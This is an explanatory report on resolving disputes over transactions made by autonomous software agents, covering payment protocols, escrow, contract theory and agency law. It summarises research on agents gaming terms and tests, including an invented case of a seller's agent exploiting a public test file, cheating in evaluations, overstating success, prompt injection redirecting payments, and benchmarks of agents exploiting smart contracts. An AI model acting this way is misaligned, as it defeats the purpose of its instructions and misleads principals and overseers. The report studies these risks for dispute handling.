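# Resolving disputes over transactions executed by autonomous software agents

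## How software agents trade, and a disputed deal to follow

A software agent is a program, now often built on a language model, that makes or performs deals for a person or company, its principal, without the principal approving each step. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, whether it acts directly or through its own agent. Software agents already buy data, computing power and advertising, and some sell services to one another. Disputes over their deals differ from ordinary commercial disputes because neither side may have had a human read the terms before the money moved.

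Nobody knows quite how large this trade is. A common measure is the number of payments made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service as part of a web request. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis: on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase incubated, the running total of x402 payments was only about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 but had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. This count overstates the trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, and found that about 85% of them ran in closed loops or stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. They put the value of the independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million.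 Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, also concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents. The average payment in Ling and colleagues' data is about 32 cents, so the $12,000 deal described below is far larger than what agents typically settle this way today.

### One purchase, by card and on a blockchain

In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026), Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a snack bar gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent pays for the advertising and buys images, music and a script. Suppose the agent is now ready to buy the images.

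If the agent pays by card, the process starts with its owner's instruction. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), this instruction becomes a mandate, a signed record of what the owner allowed the agent to do and within what limits. The agent chooses the images and accepts the seller's price. One mandate then proves to the seller that the owner authorised the purchase, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2. Another goes to the company that manages the owner's payment methods, which verifies it and issues a credential of limited scope. Before any money moves, the bank behind this kind of credential (the issuer) checks the seller, the amount and the expiry date, as You, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Signed but Unbound*. Settlement, the actual transfer of the money, commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy*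 (2026).

Even then the seller cannot be sure of keeping the payment. Visa describes the dispute process in its *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024). The cardholder complains to the issuer. If the issuer finds a right to dispute, it returns the transaction to the seller's bank (the acquirer). If the complaint is valid, the acquirer takes the amount out of the seller's account. The seller may contest this with documents. A seller who cannot answer the complaint bears the loss, but the acquirer covers it if the account is empty. The permitted grounds are broad. For example, Visa's *Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.3* covers both services that do not match their description and mere disagreement about quality.

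The same purchase takes fewer steps on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. The owner loads the agent's wallet with stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar, and the agent can then spend them without asking for approval. When the agent requests an image, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation that specifies the payer, the recipient, the amount and a time window. An intermediary called the facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, where the stablecoin's smart contract checks the signed fields and moves the money.

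Payment finality is the point after which the system that carried a payment will not reverse it. A card payment becomes final only when the time limits for disputes have run out, while a standard x402 payment becomes final almost at once. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes standard x402 payments as irreversible once executed, and any refund as a separate payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this irreversibility as the central danger of connecting language models to blockchains, since a model's output varies from run to run.

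Instant, final payment suits a ten-cent query but not a job where the work comes after the order. For such jobs the parties can use escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until a condition is met or someone decides a dispute. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) documents both arrangements among agents on Base, where some clients pay the provider's wallet directly and others pay a shared escrow contract that releases the money later. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this type of escrow. A client pays the budget into a smart contract, and a provider submits the work. An evaluator, whom the client names at the start, then declares the job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone may trigger the refund. The evaluator can be the client, an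 outsider or another smart contract. The draft provides no way to contest a wrong decision by the evaluator, and its security notes include the line "No dispute resolution or arbitration".

A smart contract can read only what is on its own chain, so it needs a service called an oracle to supply facts about the outside world. The contract acts on the oracle's report even if the report is false. Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for a blockchain company and propose their own escrow design, acknowledge that a signed delivery receipt in their system shows only that the seller's booking system reported delivery, not that the seller delivered. A few kinds of work avoid this problem because the contract itself can verify a cryptographic proof of the result, but no such proof exists for whether a photograph shows a bicycle. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, gives the example of an agent that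 hires another for a computation and pays once the contract has verified the proof, and on that basis calls the contract agreement, escrow agent and court in one.

### Instruction, text and code

An agent's deal leaves three records: the instruction the principal gave the agent, the text the parties agreed to, and the code the program executes. Usually all three match and nobody looks at them again, but any two can differ.

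You and colleagues studied the gap between what an agent is instructed to do and what the code enforces, which they call the authority gap. A mandate can specify the merchant, the order, the amount and the facilitator, but the stablecoin's contract enforces only the fields in the signed payment, and an ordinary x402 payment does not include the order among them. The researchers ran payments against local copies of the deployed contracts and tried to pass off each one as payment for a different order at the same price. The on-chain check available to the seller accepted the wrong order in all 300 trials. When the researchers wrote a digital fingerprint of the agreed terms into a spare field of the signature, the check accepted none. They also sampled 26,653 real payment authorisations on Base and found that 98.7% had used a route that lets anyone holding the signature submit the payment. The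 recipient and the amount were still fixed, but a principal's choice of who may submit a payment often goes unenforced.

Text and code can also disagree. In ERC-8183, the client describes the job in a text field that the contract stores but never tests. The draft's sample program also departs slightly from its specification. The specification requires the client to state the expected price when paying into escrow, so that the payment fails if the provider has changed the price, but the program omits this check. A client that read the specification and ran the program could therefore pay a price raised at the last moment, up to the amount it had allowed the contract to draw.

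When the text of a deal differs from a principal's instruction, the usual cause is that the agents had to translate the instruction into something they could measure. A principal asks for good work, for example, and the two agents settle on a score, a deadline or a count. Each such term has a purpose, meaning what it was there to secure, as a reasonable person in the parties' position would understand it. People have to infer that purpose from the three records and the circumstances, and they can disagree about the result.

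### The image-labelling deal

In this invented example, a company tells its agent to have 10,000 images accurately labelled for no more than $12,000. The agent finds a seller, also acting through an agent, and the two agree on 10,000 labelled images for $12,000. The buyer's agent pays the money into escrow in a smart contract. The seller earns it if the labels are at least 95% accurate on an agreed test file of 500 of the 10,000 images, for which the correct labels are already known. A scoring service, acting as the oracle, compares the seller's labels with the file and reports the percentage to the contract.

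The seller's agent finds that the file is public, so it can identify the 500 images that decide the payment. It labels 490 of those correctly (98%), but only 5,700 of the other 9,500 (60%). Across the whole order, 6,190 labels are correct, or 61.9%. The oracle reports 98%, and the code pays. The buyer discovers the lower overall accuracy afterwards, when it checks the full set.

| Record | What it contains | Outcome |
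|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Have 10,000 images accurately labelled; spend no more than $12,000 | Budget kept, 3,810 labels wrong |
| Text | $12,000 if accuracy is at least 95% on the agreed test file | Met, at 98% |
| Code | Release the $12,000 if the reported score is 95% or more | Met, at 98% |

The text and code agree here, so a handler cannot settle the matter by finding a bug. The score on the 500 images stopped being a reliable measure of accuracy across all 10,000, because it could serve as one only while the seller treated every image alike. A seller who labelled every image with 61.9% accuracy would expect to get about 310 of the 500 right, against a pass mark of 475, and would have essentially no chance of passing by luck.

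The buyer is probably worse off than one would guess from the percentages. It paid $1.94 for each correct label, compared with about $1.26 had accuracy been 95% throughout. It also cannot simply discard the wrong labels, because 3,800 of them are unmarked among the 9,500 images outside the test file, so it has to check everything again.

This is literal exploitation, which means satisfying the words or code of a term in a way that defeats its purpose. The seller can reply that the buyer's agent accepted the test, could have insisted on a private file, and received exactly what the text required. The seller's agent may also have done this without anyone at the company knowing.

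If the buyer had paid by card, it could have complained to its bank about the quality of the labels. The card system has a way to take the money back from the seller, which this escrow lacks. But the seller would have replied that the labels matched their description and cited the 98% score. Visa advises merchants that they may need a neutral third party's opinion in disputes over quality. Like a judge, that third party would have to decide whether "accuracy" in this deal meant accuracy on the file or accuracy of the labels.

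### Disputes that look similar

A buyer can have the same complaint in three other disputes, that its agent spent the money and the buyer got nothing like what it wanted. Changing the facts of the labelling deal one at a time shows how they differ.

Suppose first that the buyer's agent had agreed to pay $15,000. It would have exceeded its instructions, and the buyer would have a complaint even if every label were perfect. The dispute would be about the agent's authority and whether the seller could rely on it.

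An agent can also make a mistake without anyone exploiting it. It might stay within its budget but send the seller the wrong folder of images, and the seller may have done honest work on what it received.

An outsider can also deceive the buyer's agent by hiding an instruction in a web page. The agent reads it and sends the $12,000 to a stranger's wallet. Algithami's survey lists this technique, prompt injection, among the main threats to agents that handle money on a blockchain. The seller has done nothing wrong but is still unpaid, and the buyer's real dispute is with the thief.

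These categories overlap somewhat. Accepting a public test file was arguably an error by the buyer's agent, and a court might well agree. The labelling deal differs from a simple error because the seller's agent noticed the weakness and used it. Whoever handles a complaint should establish early which kind of case it is, because the buyer may have a claim against the supplier of its own agent, the seller or a thief, and each claim needs different evidence.

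### The questions in order

Assume that the facts are as stated and that the buyer wants its money back. Whoever handles the dispute, whether a lawyer, a platform or a judge, has to answer these questions:

1. What had each principal authorised its agent to do, and does the law hold the principals to what their agents agreed?
2. What did the parties agree, given that the text and the code point one way and the purpose of the test points the other?
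3. If the seller did meet the terms, can the buyer still undo the bargain, for example because it was mistaken about the test and the seller's side knew?
4. Did anyone commit a crime?
5. Who should decide: a court, an arbitrator, a jury of token holders, a panel of language models?
6. How does the buyer recover the $12,000?

Each answer narrows the questions after it. If the buyer's agent had no authority to make the deal, for instance, the meaning of "accuracy" may never matter. But the buyer may need to try to secure the money before these questions are settled. Grigera Naón reports Chainalysis figures showing that roughly two-thirds of new agent wallets spend within an hour of receiving funds, so a buyer who waits for a ruling on authority may find the seller's wallet empty.

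## Why agents satisfy a term and defeat its purpose

The buyer in the labelling deal could have used a better test, but could not have written a complete contract. In economics, a complete contingent contract states what each side must do and what it receives in every possible situation. Almost nobody writes one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise looks complete, but the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither side intends to require delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

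### Why contracts have gaps

Terms have gaps partly because people do not think of everything. They also leave out things they have thought of, because drafting costs money. It is not worth paying a lawyer $500 to draft a clause that guards against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000.

Other gaps exist because some facts are hard to prove. Economists call a fact non-contractible if whoever enforces the contract cannot observe it, or cannot verify it at reasonable cost. How carefully someone worked is often non-contractible, so the parties specify something they can check, such as a score, and hope that it reflects the care taken.

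Software agents should shrink the first kind of gap, since an agent can consider and draft far more clauses than a lawyer would for the same money. They help much less when a term depends on facts that nobody can verify. A smart contract probably makes that problem worse, because it relies on an oracle for outside facts.

Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gap later with better information. A party that has noticed a gap may also keep quiet about it to keep an advantage. For example, a seller who knows that the test file is public has no commercial reason to mention it.

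### Why an optimiser finds them

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that assigns scores in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Like the drafter of a contract, the designer of a reward function cannot foresee every case. The designer also has limited time and cannot always turn the real goal into something a program can learn from. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled the targets collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and in a deal it takes the form of literal exploitation.

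A little economics shows why effort drains away from whatever a contract does not measure. Suppose a supplier puts care *m* into the part of a job that the buyer measures and care *u* into the rest. If the pay *p* depends only on the measured part, and *c* is the cost of taking care, the supplier earns

*p*(*m*) − *c*(*m*, *u*).

Extra *u* raises the supplier's costs but not its pay, so a supplier who cares only about profit supplies as little of it as possible. Raising the pass mark does not help, because that changes only *m*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from this literature, in which a teacher's bonus depends on test scores. The teacher shifts effort from creative problem-solving to test preparation, so a flat salary may serve the school better.

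Many human suppliers never look for the minimum that would satisfy a term, but an optimiser, which is any process that searches for the highest-scoring option, will tend to find it if its search is good enough. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that for nearly any proxy measure, there is some way to raise the measure while making the real objective worse. The proof does not establish that an agent will find such a way, or that much harm will follow if it does.

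Training can make an agent more likely to discover a way to satisfy a term while defeating its purpose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on small grid puzzles rewritten as text, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The most capable models of the time earned high visible rewards but failed the hidden objective, without any training on the puzzles. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models did not fix this, because they could already find a strategy that earned the visible reward and settled on it before ever trying the safe one.

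### Where the comparison with human contracts strains

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main claim is that law and custom supply terms that a contract leaves out. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it because, if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

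The paper suggests that strategic explanations for gaps, such as a party keeping quiet about one, apply less well to AI systems than to human workers, who have interests of their own. An AI system and its designer in principle share a goal, and nobody bargains with a machine over its reward function. But when two agents trade for two principals, the principals have a real contract and opposed interests, so the strategic explanations apply again.

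A flawed term in a deal hurts one side and benefits the other, unlike a flawed reward function, which hurts the people who wrote it. A seller's agent that exploits the term may therefore be doing exactly what the seller would want. Making agents more faithful to their principals would not prevent this, and might make it more common. The buyer needs the seller's agent to respect some norm towards people it does not work for.

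The robot and the vase are also a poor picture of a current language model, because the robot does not know that vases matter, while a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually explain what a term is for. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models by giving them a goal and then an ambiguous instruction from a user that conflicted with it, which is roughly the position of a seller's agent reading a buyer's terms. The stronger models found the ambiguity and used it for their own goal. Those that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict, so knowing the norm was not enough to make them follow it. The box-carrier also faces consequences, whereas an agent pays no damages and has no career to lose. Its principal does face consequences, so the outside norms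 can still work if principals expect to answer for what their agents do.

### How often models do this in tests

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users or developers did not intend. In the setting closest to commerce, the model is short of its quota on the last day of a sales quarter. It reads its emails and records confirmed sales, but it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's or one with too large a discount. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The sales setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming.

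They also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained versions gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average rise was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding ones. This supports the view that optimisation itself is part of the cause, although the researchers could not see how the leading closed models were trained.

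Newer models still cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within stated rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. From a single set of runs, METR made two estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure. When cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, which is beyond what METR considers its tasks able to measure. METR does not consider either estimate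 reliable.

Only some of these cases are literal exploitation. Much of what AISI and METR call cheating broke a stated rule, and a supplier who did that would be in breach. Other cases are gaming only from the tester's point of view. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. In 63% of the successful attempts, the reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Retrieving the fix undermines a test of skill, but a customer who wanted the bug fixed would probably be satisfied.

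Telling an agent not to game a term works better when the instruction names the exploit. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named and forbade the particular exploit, gaming fell to nearly zero in the sales setting, though it fell much less in the coding settings. General appeals have done worse. Rogero reproduces figures from an earlier METR experiment in which the original prompt led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. The figure was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked the agent to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences between these prompts may be noise, but none of the wordings came close to solving the problem. A principal can name only the exploits it has thought of, and a good drafter would have excluded those anyway.

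### What happens when agents bargain

A bad term does harm only if someone accepts it, so how carefully agents read an offer matters. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The customers wanted particular dishes or building services. A customer's gain from an order was *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of having the need met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order includes everything required and 0 otherwise.

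With an ideal search tool, the best agents came close to the highest possible total gain, but they hardly compared offers. In a test of offer order, agents took the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never, so replying first was worth 10 to 30 times more than replying later. When the number of search results rose from three to one hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o as the buying agent and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also believed fake credentials or followed instructions hidden in a business's description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all such attempts.

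The businesses and customers were synthetic, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. Their experiment is therefore evidence about the buyer's half of the labelling deal, the agent that accepted a weak test, but provides little evidence about the seller's half. Other simulations are consistent with this explanation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over a supply contract, and they reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest joint gain available. That is good performance, but an agent that nearly always reaches a deal will presumably also reach one on a flawed term. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), many buying agents revealed their budgets to the seller despite instructions not to unless strictly necessary.

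In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100. Each agent interviewed its employee, then bought and sold without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned people either the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

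People with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for the others. Asking an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and the market was not designed to be adversarial, so the trial does not show how agents treat strangers when more money is at stake. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found that parties relying on less capable models systematically lose out.

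### Finding flaws in code

When the term is code, several benchmarks measure whether agents can find the gap between the term and its purpose. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from smart contracts that attackers had exploited. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a set of flaws taken mostly from code-auditing competitions. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reran that benchmark in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* and added 22 incidents too recent for any model to have seen in training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later assembled 541 incidents in *CyberChainBench* and used 200 of them to test exploitation. The agents' attacks all took place in simulation.

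| Test | Targets | Strongest or newest models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | 405 contracts exploited in 2020–2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | At least one of ten models exploited 207 |
| EVMbench | Flaws from 40 audits | GPT-5.3-Codex | Score of 71.0%; GPT-5 scored 33.3% |
| Recent incidents | 22 attacks after mid-February 2026 | Models released by February 2026 | No success in 110 attempts |
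| CyberChainBench | 200 past attacks | GPT-5.5 | 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, averaged over cases |

In the third row, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed an exploit. Peng and colleagues suggest that high scores on older flaws may partly reflect memory. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) also found at least four flaws labelled high severity in EVMbench that nobody could exploit in practice. However, Xiao and colleagues set aside the contracts exploited after their models' training data ended, and the three best models together still broke 19 of those, about 56%. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million taken, so the number of contracts broken is a better measure of typical ability than the amount taken.

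CyberChainBench does not settle the disagreement, because its exploitation task tells the agent which function is faulty and what kind of flaw it has. But the zero comes from experiments in early March 2026 and may not hold for today's models. Patching scores were lower, reaching at most 24.5% in Huang and colleagues' tests. A flaw in code may be easier to exploit than to fix, though the two scores measure different things.

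These benchmarks measure how well an agent can attack when instructed to, so a score of 71% does not mean that an agent would attack a counterparty's contract unasked.

### How often it happens in real trade

Nobody has measured how often agents' deals end in literal exploitation. That rate is the product of three factors: the share of deals with an exploitable gap, the chance that an agent finds the gap, and the chance that it then uses it. Tests of specification gaming mostly build in the gap, so they provide evidence about the last two factors. The first depends on what agents trade and on what terms, which laboratory tests can't measure.

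One study gives a rough idea of how often agents can exploit contracts written in code. Xiao and colleagues ran two agents over 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two that they could exploit at a profit, or about one in 1,400. The exploits yielded $3,694, and running GPT-5 over the whole set cost $3,476, which left a profit of about $109 per exploit. A real attacker used one of the two flaws four days later. The contracts were all tokens on a single blockchain, and a stronger agent would presumably find more flaws, so the rate is better read as a rough minimum for such contracts than as an estimate for agents' deals in general.

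For most agent payments, the first factor is probably small. A query that costs a few cents rarely comes with a performance test worth gaming, and most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced were not independent trade. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of more than 1,900 crypto projects that advertise AI, found that most of their agents do not execute trades autonomously.

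Trouble will probably appear first in procurement, because its contracts are larger and specify quality. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a Google protocol through which agents find and negotiate with one another. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that the protocol governs how messages travel but does not ensure that the resulting bargain is fair or resists manipulation. Neither paper counts how many disputes have arisen.

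The nearest field evidence comes from coding. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real sessions with coding agents for cases where the agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. An agent that wrongly reports a job as finished could also trigger a payment from escrow. But the 2% figure should not be applied to trade, because the people in those sessions were the agents' own users and could inspect the work as it arrived.

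Complaints will also undercount the problem. The Haiku users in Anthropic's trial did not know that they had done worse, and a buyer who never checks the other 9,500 labels will not find any errors to complain about. Asking the agent is unreliable too, because models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some appeared to believe that the rules allowed what they had done. Whoever handles a complaint therefore needs records made at the time of the deal, starting with each principal's instructions to its agent.

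## Finding out what the agent was authorised to do

The law may hold a principal to a purchase it never wanted, because the seller saw only what the agent did. The principal's instructions alone therefore do not decide whether a deal is binding. Whoever handles the dispute has to find out first whether the agent's act counts as the principal's own, and then what anyone can prove about the limits the principal set.

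### Contracts that no person read

A contract made by software agents can be valid even if nobody read it. The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of the section, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The reasoning is that the required intention comes from programming and using the machine. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act similarly upholds a contract that an electronic agent helped to form, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

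UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, set out rules for deciding whose act an automated system's action is in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that countries can enact. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure governs. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

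UNCITRAL's official guide explains that the rule attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and usual trade practice. The person need not have known about the particular action. For example, a company might rent an agent from a software firm and use the agent to buy labels. The software firm runs the program, but the company set the task and the budget and receives the labels, so the purchase is the company's. The model law does not affect any claim the company may have against the software firm if the agent was defective.

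Attribution only identifies the person behind the act, and other rules, such as those on mistake, may still release that person from the contract. Businesses that want more certainty can agree on their own attribution procedure. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers model terms for automated contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved them as of the 28 May 2026 draft.

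### Why the software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" is misleading here because, in law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty. A program cannot legally agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so responsibility must fall on a user, developer, operator or another recognised party. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

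*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The company that supplies the software, unlike the software itself, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another 2024 case the paper cites, a US court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent.

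Agency law is a useful analogy because it has well-developed rules for intermediaries who exceed their authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority covers what the counterparty reasonably believes the agent may do, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A purchasing manager with a private limit of $12,000 has no actual authority to spend $15,000. But if the company gave him the title and paid for similar orders before, the seller can usually hold the company to the order, unless the seller knew or should have known of the limit.

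For a software agent, actual authority would come from the principal's instruction. Apparent authority would come from what the principal lets others see, such as a linked account, a funded wallet or a history of orders it has paid for. A private instruction limits only actual authority. A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Consumer Finance Monitor lists ratification among the ways agency law could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate, in its summary of a discussion with Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman.

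The analogy with human agents is imperfect in at least two ways. A program has no beliefs that a court could examine, so the court would presumably ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction. And a human agent who lacks authority is usually liable to the counterparty for implying that he had it. Nobody can collect damages from a program, so a court that releases the principal may leave the counterparty with the loss. This is a reason to interpret apparent authority generously.

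It matters somewhat whether a court treats the software as a tool or reasons as if it were an agent. If it is a tool, the order is the user's own act, and a private limit is no more relevant to the seller than a wrong setting on a machine. The user must then rely mainly on the law of mistake to escape the contract. If the court applies agency reasoning, the user can also escape by showing that the seller had reason to know the agent was exceeding its limits. The two approaches will often lead to the same result, because the law of mistake also tends to protect a party whose error the other side knew about. Hoffman notes that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, and whether that will be enough here is an open question.

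### A shirt the user did not want to buy

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user challenges the charge. The retailer's records show that the order came through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

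The cause is probably a permission the user gave earlier. Many websites use OAuth, a standard way to let one program use an account without its password. The user approves the connection once, and the program receives an access token. Weeks later, the token may still permit a checkout, even though the user has told the agent today not to check out. The retailer receives the valid token but not the instruction, which stays inside the provider's system, so it ships the shirt.

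The retailer can probably treat the order as the user's, because the user deployed the agent and the surprising result does not change whose act it was. By analogy with agency law, the agent had no actual authority to buy, but a valid token from the user's own account looks very much like apparent authority. The user may be able to return the shirt, or claim against the agent's provider if the provider's terms of service allow it. A user who keeps and wears the shirt has probably ratified the purchase.

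To prove any of this, an investigator first has to match the user, the provider and the particular agent across three companies' records, which may label them differently. The article describes what would make the proof reliable. A signed record would link the user's account, the agent and the task, and set limits specific to that task. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes but not to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started, and a system would check each action against them. The companies' records would also have to link to one another and make any later alteration detectable.

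### How signed mandates work

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies several of these pieces. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards and now continues the work. The current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

If the user is present, the user simply sees the final order and signs it. If the agent shops alone, the user signs "open" mandates, which state conditions instead of naming a finished order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps:

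1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows both drafts to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a seller and assembles an order, which the seller signs.
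4. The agent "closes" the mandates by adding the order and the amount, and signs them with its own key. A hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the order, ties both mandates to it.
5. The company that manages the user's payment methods checks the payment mandate, and the seller checks the checkout mandate. If either of them does not recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

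The conditions can specify approved sellers, acceptable items and quantities, a range for the amount, a total budget and a range of dates. In one example from the documentation, the user allows either of two styles of shoe and one pair of socks. An order fails the check if it includes both styles or leaves out the socks.

In a dispute, the handler recomputes the fingerprints to check whether the mandates, the order and the receipts belong together. If they do, it is hard for anyone to deny what the user approved, what the seller offered or what the payment was for. The user in the example only wanted to look at shirts and would not have signed a mandate to buy one. AP2 would therefore have prevented the purchase, but only if the retailer had required a mandate instead of accepting an ordinary access token.

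### What a mandate cannot prove

A mandate is good evidence that the user approved something, but weaker evidence that the user wanted it. The agent writes the draft, and the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If an agent turned "find" into "buy", a hurried user might approve the error without reading it, and the signed mandate would then support the retailer. As safeguards, the documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants and allows a seller who is unsure to call the user back to confirm. It also presents signed mandates as an answer to agents that "hallucinate" a purchase. Mandates address purchases that violate the conditions, but not conditions that were already wrong when the user signed.

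The signature also may not be the user's, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key once the user has consented. The user then doesn't need a separate credential, but the seller has to trust the provider's account of what the user approved, even though the provider in the shirt dispute is one of the companies that might have to pay.

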